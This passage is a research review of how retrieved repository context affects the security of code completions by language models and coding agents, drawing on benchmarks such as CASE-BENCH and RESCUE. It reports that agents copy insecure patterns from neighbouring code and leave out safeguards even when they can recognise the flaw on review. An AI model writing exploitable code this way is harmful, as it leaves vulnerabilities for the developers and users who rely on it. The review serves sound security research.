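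In REPOCOD, Liang and colleagues found that functional pass rates were higher when retrieval recall was higher, meaning that the retriever found a larger share of the relevant code. This suggests that the source of the code may be the wrong thing to compare. A file can be better context than retrieved code because it contains relevant helpers that the retriever missed.

It isn't clear which repository code is best to include, though. *SECODEPLT* relies on definitions, which Le-Anh and colleagues showed that similarity searches often miss. But *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval gave better results than providing the target function's dependencies. A definition shows what a helper does, while a similar function shows how the project uses it, including any checks around the call. Similar functions could therefore be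 more valuable for security if they include the check, or more dangerous if they omit it. Neither of the 2025 security experiments compared definitions with similar code on the same tasks.

### What can be said about "more context"

The clearest evidence comes from comparing the current file with no context. All five models in *SECODEPLT* did better with the file, and for most of them it helped more than rewording the prompt. A tool that sends a model only the function with the gap will probably get fewer completions that are both correct and secure than one that sends the whole file. The most likely reason is that a model without the file has to guess more names and interfaces, but the scores don't prove that.

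The effect of context beyond the current file on security depends on which code the tool adds and which model receives it. The definitions in *SECODEPLT* brought small gains for every model. In SecRepoBench, replacing the file with retrieved functions clearly helped Claude and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite in at least one setting, made no difference to Llama and probably hurt o1. These results count against any general rule that wider context makes completions safer or less safe.

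Part of the uncertainty comes from replacing one kind of context with another. When o1's score drops after BM25 results replace the file, the drop could come from removing the file's code or from adding the retrieved code. A developer's editor can usually send the file and retrieved code together. A cleaner experiment would keep the file in every prompt, add code from elsewhere, and report both how many completions work and how many are secure. Yu and colleagues keep the complete target file in every prompt, so their comparison covers only context added beyond that file.

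## Does more retrieved code make completions safer?

The CASE-BENCH study by Yu and colleagues tested eleven retrieval methods built to help models write working code. Compared with providing the target file alone, these methods changed the secure pass rate by between −1.1 and +3.7 percentage points. A repository excerpt of about 118,000 tokens left the rate almost unchanged. Follow-up tests that varied the amount and position of the added code suggest some reasons for these results.

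### One task, 19 contexts

The 145 tasks come from 144 CVEs in 51 projects, which use seven programming languages. Memory-safety flaws, such as the overflow in `read_name`, account for 65 tasks. Another 42 concern injection, in which a program runs untrusted text as part of a command or database query, and 25 concern access control. Six models from five developers completed every task with 19 different contexts, three times each:

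145 tasks × 19 contexts × 6 models × 3 runs = 49,590 completions

Three of the models are proprietary, and the other three have downloadable weights. The proprietary models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were no longer the newest models when the paper appeared in November 2026.

Each prompt contains the neutral task description, the target file with its gap, and a block of extra context. The prompts never mention that the task comes from a vulnerability, and security comes up only in a few conditions that deliberately add security advice or security-related code.

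In the baseline, the extra block is empty, but the model still has the whole target file. The experiment therefore can't show how much the file itself helps, which *SECODEPLT* tried to measure.

Yu and colleagues rebuilt the eleven methods in a single pipeline and capped the context at 8,000 tokens, not counting the target file. The methods choose code in different ways:

- InCoder-FIM and LongCoder-Mem draw mainly on the target file. The first repeats the code around the gap, and the second adds declarations that the file imports.
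- CCEval-BM25 and ReACC-Hybrid search for similar code. RepoCoder-Iter searches, has the model write a draft, and then searches again with the draft as its query.
- ProCC-Multi has a language model write several kinds of query, and an algorithm learns which kind to use.
- RepoBench-R, DevEval-Dep and RLPG-Proposal follow the structure of the project, such as its imports and dependencies.
- SWE-agent-Ret and ClaudeCode-Ret use coding agents as retrievers.

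The rebuilt versions may behave differently from the originals, especially in languages that the originals didn't support.

### More working code, most of it exploitable

The table compares the baseline to the long repository excerpt and to two of the eleven methods: ProCC-Multi, which had the highest functional pass rate, and ClaudeCode-Ret, which had the highest secure pass rate. The last column is the correct-but-exploitable rate divided by the functional pass rate.

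| Added to the target file | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Exploitable share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9 | 12.6 | 78 |
| Repository excerpt, about 118,000 tokens | 60.9 | 12.1 | 80 |
| ProCC-Multi | 65.1 | 14.9 | 77 |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 63.8 | 16.3 | 74 |

Compared with giving the model only the target file, ProCC-Multi raised the functional pass rate by 8.2 points, but it also raised the rate of correct but exploitable completions by 5.9 points. CCEval-BM25 raised these rates by 3.4 and 4.5 points, so it produced fewer correct and secure completions than the target file alone.

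Retrieval didn't reliably improve correctness either. Across the eleven methods, changes in the functional pass rate ranged from −4.8 to +8.2 points, and five methods lowered it. The average change was +1.2 points, compared with +0.7 for the secure pass rate. RepoBench-R, which supplies imported definitions, had the lowest functional pass rate. In *SECODEPLT*, definitions from other files had helped every model slightly. But clangd collected those definitions using the complete vulnerable function, whereas RepoBench-R used a file with code missing.

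Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieval built for functionality improves correctness more than security, a pattern *RealSec-bench* (2026) had reported for Java. In percentage points, this is true of the methods that did well. It's less clear in relative terms, because ClaudeCode-Ret produced 12% more working completions than the baseline and 29% more completions that were secure. But the baseline was so low that five in six of ClaudeCode-Ret's completions were still either broken or exploitable.

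ClaudeCode-Ret raised the secure pass rate most, by 6.4 points, where a secure completion depended on one of the project's own functions (level L2). The rate rose by 2.0 points where generic code was enough (L1) and by 0.8 points where the completion had to follow a rule specific to the repository (L3). On the 25 access-control tasks, it rose from 2.0% to 2.9%, or from about 9 to about 13 secure completions out of 450.

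Yu and colleagues suggest that the queries cause the problem. The methods build them from the code around the gap and the task description, which indicate what the new code should do but not which policy limits it. A permission rule in a central access-control file looks nothing like a page that edits records, so the search is more likely to find another page that edits records without checking permissions.

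No single method was best on every task. Yu and colleagues also used two of the runs to pick the best method for each task and model, then scored that method on the third run. The secure pass rate was still only 19.6%, and a real tool couldn't pick methods this way because it would have to run the exploit first. The result does show that some methods find useful code that others miss.

### How small a gain the study could detect

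None of the eleven methods differed significantly from using the target file alone. They may have no effect on security, or the effect may be too small to detect with 145 tasks.

Six projects supply 67 of the tasks, and tasks from the same project tend to have similar results. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole projects instead of single tasks. The 95% interval for the secure pass rate is 9.3% to 16.2% for the baseline and 12.8% to 20.1% for ClaudeCode-Ret.

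These intervals overlap a good deal, but they don't account for the use of the same tasks in both conditions. Yu and colleagues tested the differences with a statistical model that allows for variation between projects, between tasks, and between models on the same task. They adjusted the p-values for the 18 comparisons they had planned in advance. The estimated odds of a secure completion were 35% higher with ClaudeCode-Ret, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (adjusted p = 0.19).

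A pilot run indicated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5.6 points in the secure pass rate, and a lower chance of detecting smaller gains. Yu and colleagues had decided beforehand that 3 points would matter in practice, so the study could easily miss a gain they consider worthwhile.

The null result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these methods, but only weak evidence against a modest one. ClaudeCode-Ret is the most promising candidate, but its 3.7 points are probably an overestimate, because it scored highest of eleven methods and chance usually inflates the top score in such a comparison.

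Memorisation could also distort the comparison. Half of the vulnerabilities date from 2020 or earlier, so the models may have seen the repaired code in training. To check, Yu and colleagues rewrote 40 tasks without changing what the programs do, and the secure pass rates changed by at most 1.6 points.

### The first A.S.E benchmark

Neither version of *A.S.E*, an earlier benchmark from an overlapping team, shows how the amount of context affects security. In the preprint, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that they varied the context up to 128,000 tokens, but their results compare 26 models, several reasoning modes and four types of vulnerability, not different context budgets. For the conference version, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same input length of 64,000 tokens.

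The benchmark has 120 tasks, made from 40 web projects and 80 rewritten variants of them. The prompt contains the target file, other files that BM25 selects, and the project's README. To check security by static analysis, experts wrote CodeQL or Joern rules for each vulnerability, which search code for dangerous patterns. A completion counts as secure if it reduces the number of alerts. The benchmark has no functional tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.7 out of 100 for security, which isn't comparable with the secure pass rates in CASE-BENCH.

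Lian and colleagues nevertheless say that when using AI for security problems, it is essential to give the model related files and call chains, not just isolated snippets. Their experiment didn't test this, since every model received the same kind of context. Yu and colleagues later included the same combination of BM25 files and README among their 19 contexts. That combination had a functional pass rate of 59.7% and a secure pass rate of 12.4%, compared with 56.9% and 12.6% for the target file alone. Adding these files to a complete target file therefore did not measurably improve security, though the advice may still be right when the model would otherwise see only isolated snippets.

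### From 1,000 to 32,000 tokens

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of context size directly by varying the context cap from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens for four retrieval methods, using three of the six models. Given only the target file, these models had a secure pass rate of 13.5%. ReACC-Hybrid raised it to 16.6% at 8,000 tokens, but only to 14.6% at 32,000. RepoCoder-Iter and DevEval-Dep did best at 4,000 tokens. The fourth method, which selects code for security, levelled off at 8,000 because it had little more code to add.

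The 3.1-point rise and 2.0-point fall are both small for an experiment of this size, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. But three methods all peaked well below the largest budget, which makes it more believable that extra code stops helping at some point.

As its context grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, ReACC-Hybrid kept finding more of the definitions that the developers' fix refers to. But the share of its contexts that contained an insecure exemplar also rose, from 41% to 90%. These percentages must refer to the 74 tasks whose repositories contain an exemplar, since a retriever can't find one in the others. They correspond to about 30 tasks at 8,000 tokens and 67 at 32,000.

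The extra exemplars could account for much of the decline. In a separate test, inserting a single exemplar into a retrieved context raised the correct-but-exploitable rate by 4.8 points. Applied to the 37 additional tasks, this gives

(37 / 145) × 4.8 ≈ 1.2 points

which is over half of the 2.0-point fall. The estimate is rough, because a long context can contain several exemplars, and it can also contain additional safeguards that work against them.

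The density of security-relevant code fell at the same time, from 0.19 to 0.06. If density means the share of tokens, the context held about 1,500 relevant tokens at the lower cap and 1,900 at the higher one. Quadrupling the budget would then have added only about 400 relevant tokens and about 23,600 other tokens.

### Irrelevant code and buried safeguards

Those 23,600 tokens might also do harm just by taking up space, as the dilution hypothesis predicts. Yu and colleagues tested this by appending 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to an existing context. The correct-but-exploitable rate rose by at most 0.9 points, which suggests that unrelated code rarely turns a secure completion into an exploitable one. The added code may still have made some completions incorrect, since this rate doesn't count completions that stopped working.

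The position of a safeguard had a larger effect. Yu and colleagues moved the safeguard to different places within contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Placing it in the middle lowered the secure pass rate by 0.6 points in the shortest context and 5.9 points in the longest. Language models often use information in the middle of a long prompt less than information near either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

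The two results are compatible. Code appended to the end of a context leaves the safeguard near the beginning, or at least among the first few thousand tokens. A safeguard in the middle of a 64,000-token context has about 32,000 tokens on either side. Added length can therefore be almost harmless in one prompt and harmful in another, depending on where the important code is.

If a tool orders retrieved code by similarity to the gap, a safeguard that looks unlike the gap will come late in the list. The tool will then leave the safeguard out if the context budget is small, and may put it in the part of the prompt where the model is least likely to use it if the budget is large.

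### Length or competition?

Studies outside security conflict on whether longer context is harmful in itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could already solve and inserted filler between the necessary information and the question. The coding problems came from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, the share solved by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell by 19.4 percentage points. The shares for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.0 fell by 1.8 to 4.8 points at that length, although Gemini's had fallen by 11 points at 7,500 tokens.

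In a stricter test, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the two open models but numbered the remaining tokens as if it were still there. Llama's score on the coding problems fell by 50 points. They concluded that input length alone can lower a model's performance.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this explanation. A language model decides how much each earlier token should influence its next word by giving every token a score and converting the scores into shares of attention. The share of the token that matters is

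share = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^t over all other tokens)

where s is that token's score and t stands for the score of each other token. Suppose that e^s is 1,000. A thousand irrelevant tokens that contribute 0.1 each add only 100 to the denominator, and the share remains at 91%. A single rival token with the same score as the important one reduces it to 50%.

Liu tested this with a lookup task in which small models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed above 95% accuracy with 32,000 tokens of neutral text. When statements in the same format as the right answer filled the same space, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the item in question. Hiding neutral filler from the model, as Du and colleagues had done, cut accuracy to about 50%, even though the same filler hardly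 affected accuracy when visible. The hidden-filler test therefore probably exaggerates the harm from length, because hiding text leaves a gap in the position numbering that models never encounter in training.

The CASE-BENCH results look similar to those from the lookup task. Irrelevant code did little damage, and neither did neutral text in the lookup task. An unchecked function that resembles the code being completed can compete with the safeguard, as a wrong lookup code competes with the right one. Competition may also contribute to the position effect, since 64,000 tokens of real code probably contain more competing passages than random words or numbers do.

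The comparison is only an analogy, however. Most of Liu's evidence comes from models with at most three billion parameters and from a task that involves no programming. Longer input sometimes hurt performance there too, as when about 4,000 tokens of blank padding reduced one model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%.

### Why 118,000 tokens didn't help

On average, the long repository excerpt contained 63% of the definitions that the developers' fix refers to, compared with 12% for the target file alone. With the excerpt, the functional pass rate rose by 4.0 points, which suggests that the models used some of the added code, but the secure pass rate fell by 0.5 points. If missing definitions were the main cause of vulnerabilities, the excerpt should have made completions much safer.

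The most likely reasons are insecure examples and badly placed safeguards. The excerpt begins with the target file's directory, which often contains similar functions with the same flaw. A permission rule from another part of the project could appear anywhere in the excerpt or be cut off. Yu and colleagues didn't test these effects separately in the 118,000-token prompt, so it is unclear which matters more.

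Context length may also contribute, since the test with irrelevant code stopped at 32,000 tokens and so couldn't rule out an effect beyond that. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents and found a median loss of 10.4 points in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. But a general decline in accuracy should also have produced more broken code, and the excerpt produced less.

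Retrieving smaller pieces of code can improve completions even when security isn't the aim. In *Beyond More Context*, Yusuf (2025) found that retrieving chunks of code improved Python completions by 6% over the best method that retrieved whole files. The difference in security in CASE-BENCH was much larger. When Yu and colleagues supplied only the safeguards and the path of the untrusted input, both of which experts had marked by hand, the context averaged 2,700 tokens and the secure pass rate was 24.8%, twice the rate with the 118,000-token excerpt.

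## What happens when one safeguard or one bad example is added or removed

The 2,700 tokens that experts marked by hand led to twice as many secure completions as the 118,000-token excerpt, but the two contexts differ in length, order, safeguards and insecure examples. The contexts that any two retrievers select differ in the same ways. If one retriever leads to safer code, the cause could be a permission check that it included or an unchecked function that it left out. To find the cause, researchers have to change a single piece of code while keeping the task, the model and the rest of the context fixed.

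### One edit and its control

Deleting one piece of code from a prompt also shortens the prompt and moves up everything after the gap. *RepoScope* (2025), which presents a retrieval method designed for correctness, removed one kind of context at a time. Removing similar functions lowered DeepSeek-V3's score the most, by 11.38%. Per token, however, the functions that call the target and the chains of calls around it contributed more, so accounting for length changed the ranking.

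Yu and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each removal with a control that fills the gap:

```
Base:     attack path | safeguard                    | other code
Removal:  attack path | other code
Control:  attack path | irrelevant code, same length | other code
```

If the removal and the control lower the secure pass rate by the same amount, the drop comes from losing the safeguard's content, not from the change in length or position. For insertions, the control is irrelevant code of the same length, put in the same place as the inserted example.

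Most edits start from the reference context, which is Yu and colleagues' name for the 2,700 hand-marked tokens that contain only the safeguards and the path of the untrusted input (the attack path). Others start from the context selected by ClaudeCode-Ret, the best of the ordinary retrieval methods. Yu and colleagues tested the edits on three of the six models. Together with the tests of context length, this required 49,140 completions. They hadn't planned to test the effects of the edits for significance, so the results are estimates.

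### What each kind of safeguard is worth

The annotators had sorted safeguards by function, so one kind could be removed at a time. The examples in the table are invented, except the OpenEMR permission.

| Removed code | Example | Fall in secure pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe API: does a risky job safely | A copying function that also checks the destination's size | 8.1 |
| Validator: rejects bad input | A function that refuses overlong names | 6.7 |
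| Policy: defines what is allowed | OpenEMR's permission for amendments | 5.2 |
| Caller contract: what callers must guarantee | A note that callers of `take_bytes` must check the destination | 3.9 |

When irrelevant code filled the gap, the drops were nearly as large, at 3.6 to 7.7 points, so length and position explain very little of the effect. The order of the rows is less certain than the drops themselves, because each row covers a different set of tasks. A validator, for example, can be removed only from a context that has one.

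On access-control tasks, removing only the policy lowered the secure pass rate by 11.3 points. That is a large drop, given that the six models together reached only 17.6% with the complete reference context.

Irrelevant code has no security theme, so the control doesn't rule out priming. A separate test suggests that priming is weak, because adding security code from an unrelated project to the target file raised the secure pass rate by 0.3 points.

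The results of adding safeguards agree with the results of removing them. When Yu and colleagues added the missing safeguards to ClaudeCode-Ret's context, the secure pass rate rose by 5.9 points. This edit had no matched control, but the extra length probably doesn't explain the improvement, since irrelevant code had never helped much. The researchers also tested context from a method that automatically traces untrusted input through the project. This context raised the secure pass rate by 6.0 points over the target file alone. Most of that gain came from the guards, the conditions that decide whether execution reaches the sensitive operation. After the researchers deleted them, the gain was only 1.2 points.

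### Exploitable or merely broken

These falls support the argument that missing definitions and rules lead to vulnerabilities, but they also overstate it. Of the secure completions that disappeared when a safeguard was removed, 56% to 62% became correct but exploitable. The rest stopped working. For the safe API, the split works out as

8.1 × 0.56 ≈ 4.5 points and 8.1 × 0.62 ≈ 5.0 points

so between 4.5 and 5.0 of the 8.1 points went to code that an attacker could exploit, and the other 3.1 to 3.6 points to code that failed in ordinary use.

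A safe API does work the program needs as well as protecting it. If the API isn't in the model's context, the model may write code that fails to build or fails a test, or code that does the same work another way but omits the API's security check.

The split seems to depend little on which kind of safeguard was missing, even though a missing function would be expected to break code more often than a missing rule. A wrong guess about a rule can break code too, as it did when completions for OpenEMR required administrator rights.

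### Adding a bad example

Evidence that neighbouring code can make a model's suggestions less safe dates from the first year of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of Copilot a short Python web program that was missing a function to delete an email address from a database. They made 16 variations of the prompt, requested up to 25 suggestions for each, and used CodeQL to look for injection flaws in the database queries. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the file also contained a safe database function, none of 18 were, and when that added function was itself vulnerable, 17 of 18 were. Trivial changes also affected the results, with 13 of 23 suggestions vulnerable after words in comments and names were misspelled, and 10 of 25 after one comment was reworded. Because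 such small changes can shift the rate, the result for the vulnerable function is much clearer evidence of an effect than the result for the safe one.

The Copilot experiment used a single task with functions the researchers wrote themselves, and they didn't test whether the suggestions worked. The CASE-BENCH edits extend the idea to 74 tasks and to insecure code already in the projects, with functional tests, working exploits and a control for length. They also show whether a good example protects against a bad one, which the Copilot experiment couldn't.

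Yu and colleagues inserted one insecure exemplar at a random position in the reference context and left every safeguard in place. The correct-but-exploitable rate rose by 6.3 points, so the safeguards did not fully offset the exemplar. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised the rate by only 0.6 points, which makes imitation of the exemplar a much better explanation than dilution of the context. In ClaudeCode-Ret's context, the exemplar raised the rate by 4.8 points, perhaps because some of those contexts already contained an insecure exemplar.

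Some of the 6.3 points may come from completions that would otherwise have been broken rather than secure, because an unchecked function still shows the model how to do the task. Turning broken code into working, exploitable code is also a bad outcome for a developer who relies on tests, since a failing test no longer draws attention to it.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of AI coding security with its own experiments, concluded by contrast that models don't pick up vulnerabilities from a single example. It tested six models on 200 short functions from a collection of real vulnerabilities, once with the vulnerable version and once with the patched one, and checked whether the code they wrote contained the same flaw. The vulnerable version raised the rate of reproduced flaws by 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant.

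The survey's counts give some reason for doubt. On average, each model reproduced 47.8 flaws only after seeing the vulnerable version and 31.2 only after seeing the patched one, or about 287 against 187 over six models. The survey used Fisher's exact test, which assumes the two groups are independent, although every function appeared in both. A paired test might have detected a modest effect. The survey also used a prompt to detect vulnerabilities, whereas Yu and colleagues used exploits, so detection errors could have hidden part of any difference. The two studies are compatible if one bad example has a real but small effect.

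Experiments without a control can greatly exaggerate the effect of a bad example. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) tested Zeta, an open model that predicts a programmer's next edit, by putting insecure code in one part of its context at a time. When the insecure code was in another file that the prompt drew on, every suggestion was insecure; when it was in the history of recent edits, 33% were. But Zeta also chose weak cryptography in 90% of cases with no bad example in its context. The paper tested each part of the context with a different type of flaw and no matching clean version, so the rates don't measure how much the bad examples contributed.

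### The same function with and without its check

Yu and colleagues used only exemplars they found in the projects, rather than writing vulnerable code themselves. This keeps the examples realistic, but a natural exemplar differs from irrelevant code both in lacking a check and in resembling the gap. A closer comparison would use the same function with and without its check.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares what coding agents write when similar code in the repository has a safeguard and when it doesn't. Because agents choose their own context, the researchers edited the repository and left the prompt alone. In one task, from the smart card software OpenSC, the agent has to write code that builds a file path. A driver for another type of card contains similar code. In one version of the repository, that code checks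 that the path still fits, and in the other it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol read the similar code in both versions. It included the check when the driver had it and left it out when the driver didn't, and the exploit succeeded against the code without the check.

Across 20 such pairs from five C and C++ projects, all five agents produced a smaller share of completions that built and withstood the exploit in the insecure version. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, from 91% to 42%. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer and stronger models are also affected.

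The gap is much larger than 6.3 points, but the two figures measure different things. Sun and colleagues chose tasks for which similar code existed, and compared a repository in which the related code was secure with one in which it was insecure. The drop therefore combines the effects of removing good examples and adding bad ones. They also had no functional tests for these tasks, so code that compiled but did the wrong thing could count as a success.

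A second experiment separates the two effects. The agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to finished applications that it didn't depend on. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Exposure and imitation both had modest effects of about the same size. When the neighbours' flaws were of a type that couldn't occur in the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent. Agents evidently copy particular patterns rather than becoming careless whenever the surrounding project is.

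When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge isn't the main reason they wrote it. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. An explanation given afterward may not describe what really produced the code, but this one is consistent with the effect of the edits.

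Warning the agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs narrowed the gap for all five, but didn't close it for any of them. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, good or bad. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that commented-out faulty code led Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, to write more defects. Explicit instructions to ignore that code were similarly limited in effect, reducing the defects by at most 21.84%.

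### Recognising a safeguard by its name

Renaming a safeguard in the prompt can make it less useful, even if its behaviour doesn't change. Yu and colleagues gave safeguards neutral names throughout the repository, so that `check_permission` might become `helper_12`. The secure pass rate fell by 3.1 points overall, with a drop of 4.6 points on web tasks but only 1.2 on memory-safety tasks. They infer that models partly recognise safeguards by name.

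Other research makes this plausible. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs and asked models to summarise what the code was for. GPT-4o's score for whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and its summaries tended to become line-by-line descriptions. On solutions to programming puzzles, where names are short and the algorithm shows the purpose, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when a variable's type could be worked out from nearby code, renaming the variable changed the accuracy of three older models by about three points at most.

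The difference between web and memory-safety tasks fits this pattern. The comparison `n > r->left` shows what it guards against, regardless of the name of the function around it. A permission check often looks up a value and returns yes or no, so its name may be the clearest sign that it should run before a sensitive operation.

However, the renaming test had no matched control, so the 3.1-point difference may have another explanation. A model that memorised a well-known project during training may call a safeguard by its original name, which no longer exists, causing the code to fail. Renaming ordinary helper functions as well would show how much of the difference comes from such errors and how much from a failure to recognise the safeguard.

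## Context chosen for security, and why failures remain

Ordinary retrievers often miss the safeguard that a completion needs. On the 145 CASE-BENCH tasks, Yu and colleagues tested two methods that search for safeguards deliberately. One follows untrusted input through the project and collects the checks along the way, and the other brings in security knowledge from other projects. Both had a higher secure pass rate than any of the eleven ordinary retrievers, but most of the code that models wrote using them was still broken or exploitable.

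### Following untrusted input through the project

Static analysers find many flaws by tracing data from a source, where untrusted input enters the program, to a sink, an operation that an attacker could misuse. Source-sink slicing uses the same kind of trace to choose context.

Take the OpenEMR flaw CVE-2022-2732, where only `demographics.php` checked the amendment permission and the page for amending records did not. With the vulnerable part of the amendment page removed, the method takes five steps:

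1. It finds the two ends of the path. The sources are untrusted values that reach the gap, such as the fields of a submitted amendment. The sinks are sensitive operations that the program can reach after the gap, such as writing to the database.
2. It collects the paths between them, going at most two function calls away, together with their guards, such as permission checks.
3. In a web application, it also links each request to the forms that send it, since a form and the page that handles it may have no function call between them. It recognises guards by their effect, such as stopping after a failed permission check, so nobody has to list the project's own permission functions. In OpenEMR, this step leads from the amendment request to its form and then to the check in `demographics.php`.
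4. It puts the shortest paths first. Each path starts with its guards, followed by the other code in the order in which the data flows. The list stops at the budget of 8,000 tokens.
5. If it finds no path, it adds nothing, and the model sees only the target file.

The method uses the general lists of sources and sinks in CodeQL and Joern, so nobody has to specify the vulnerability in advance. Its contexts average 4,100 tokens. Together with the target file, they contain 74% of the definitions that the developers' fix refers to, compared with 47% for the longer contexts from ClaudeCode-Ret, the best ordinary retriever.

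The idea comes from work on correctness. Cheng, Wu and Hu (2024), in *Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion*, traced where a variable's type came from. In their example, a model had to complete a line beginning `newSignal.` and made up an attribute. The trace led through two files to the class `Signal`, and with that class's definition in the prompt, the model called a real method. On average, their method raised exact matches with the original code by 3.43 percentage points over the best earlier method. Their trace collects definitions, and Yu and colleagues added a search for guards.

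### Security knowledge from other projects

CodeGuarder adds security knowledge from vulnerability databases to the code it retrieves. Yu and colleagues rebuilt its knowledge base without the vulnerabilities in CASE-BENCH so it couldn't reveal the answers.

In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) describe a similar system in more detail. They grouped 704 known vulnerabilities and their fixes by type of weakness, then had GPT-4o summarise the causes and remedies for each group. One of the resulting guidelines is to replace `yaml.load()`, which can run code hidden in a data file, with `yaml.safe_load()`. They also trimmed the example fixes by slicing, keeping only the statements that affect the repaired lines or depend on them. RESCUE slices old fixes from other projects, whereas source-sink slicing selects code from the current project.

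For each new task, a model first writes a draft and describes what could go wrong. RESCUE searches its knowledge base using the functions that the draft calls, the likely cause of a vulnerability, and the draft's code. It picks up to four types of weakness, finds the most relevant secure example among them, and adds that example and its guideline to the prompt.

Shi and Zhang tested six models on 94 short programming tasks, using unit tests and CodeQL checks. They report that their method raised the models' average secure pass rate from 57.8% to 64.1%, which was 4.8 points above the second-best method.

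They also removed the slicing and gave three of the models the full examples:

| Model | Secure pass rate, sliced → full (%) | Functional pass rate, sliced → full (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 65.6 → 61.0 | 87.9 → 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.8 → 62.6 | 86.2 → 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2 → 52.7 | 77.6 → 74.3 |

Full examples lowered the secure pass rate by 3.4 points on average and the functional pass rate by 4.6. The share of working code that was also secure hardly changed. It rose from 75% to 76% for DeepSeek, stayed at 75% for Qwen and fell from 72% to 71% for Llama. Slicing seems mainly to have helped the models write more working code by keeping irrelevant program logic from distracting them.

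The choice of query mattered too. The three models averaged 61.0% when RESCUE searched only by the likely cause of a vulnerability, and 56.6% when it searched only by similar code. This fits Yu and colleagues' explanation for the weak results of ordinary retrievers, which is that the queries describe what the code should do and not what could go wrong.

The tasks in this test were self-contained, so there were no project rules for the models to use. Outside knowledge can lead a model to add a permission check before code changes a medical record, but it doesn't include the fact that OpenEMR has a separate permission for amendments.

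### How much the two methods gained

The table shows the CASE-BENCH results when Yu and colleagues added security-related context or a short instruction to write secure code. The placebo is security code from an unrelated project, and the reference context is the hand-marked context.

| Added to the target file | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Correct but exploitable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
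| Nothing | 56.9 | 12.6 | 44.3 |
| Placebo | 56.2 | 12.9 | 43.3 |
| Security reminder | 55.1 | 13.9 | 41.2 |
| CodeGuarder | 58.8 | 16.8 | 42.0 |
| Source-sink slice | 61.2 | 18.1 | 43.1 |
| Reference context | 62.3 | 24.8 | 37.5 |

CodeGuarder raised the secure pass rate by 4.2 points over the target file alone, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.07). Source-sink slicing raised it by 5.5 points, a significant difference (adjusted p = 0.006). The gain from slicing was 4.9 points when every project counted equally and 5.2 points without the six largest projects, so it doesn't depend on a few large projects.

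Both methods produced more working code and also slightly lowered the rate of correct but exploitable code, which had risen with the best ordinary retrievers.

The reference context gained 12.2 points, so source-sink slicing recovered

5.5 / 12.2 ≈ 45%

of the improvement from hand-picked context. The remainder isn't a strict limit on what a better retriever could add, since experts selected the reference context to explain the results and not to maximise the score.

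Some of these gains could still come from priming, the effect of a security theme alone. Source-sink slicing scored 5.2 points above the placebo and 4.2 above the reminder, while CodeGuarder scored 3.9 and 2.9 points above them. None of these four differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The placebo and the reminder had little effect, so priming probably explains only a small part of the gains, but the study was too small to confirm this.

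### Where the gains were

The results for different kinds of task offer further evidence against priming. The next table shows the change in secure pass rate, in points, by how much a secure solution depends on the repository:

| Level | Source-sink slice | Reference context |
|---|---|---|
| L1: generic code is enough | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| L2: needs a function from the project | +6.8 | +14.8 |
| L3: needs a rule specific to the repository | +7.4 | +17.0 |

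The gains from the slices were much larger at L2 and L3, which has no obvious explanation if the slices only made models more cautious. ClaudeCode-Ret did almost as well as the slices at L2 but gained only 0.8 points at L3. A search for similar code can find a useful function, but finding a project's rules seems to require a search that follows the data.

The type of weakness also mattered. These are secure pass rates in percent:

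| Weakness | Tasks | Target file only | CodeGuarder | Source-sink slice | Reference context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 65 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 19.9 | 26.2 |
| Injection | 42 | 13.4 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Access control | 25 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 17.6 |
| Other | 13 | 12.0 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 20.9 |

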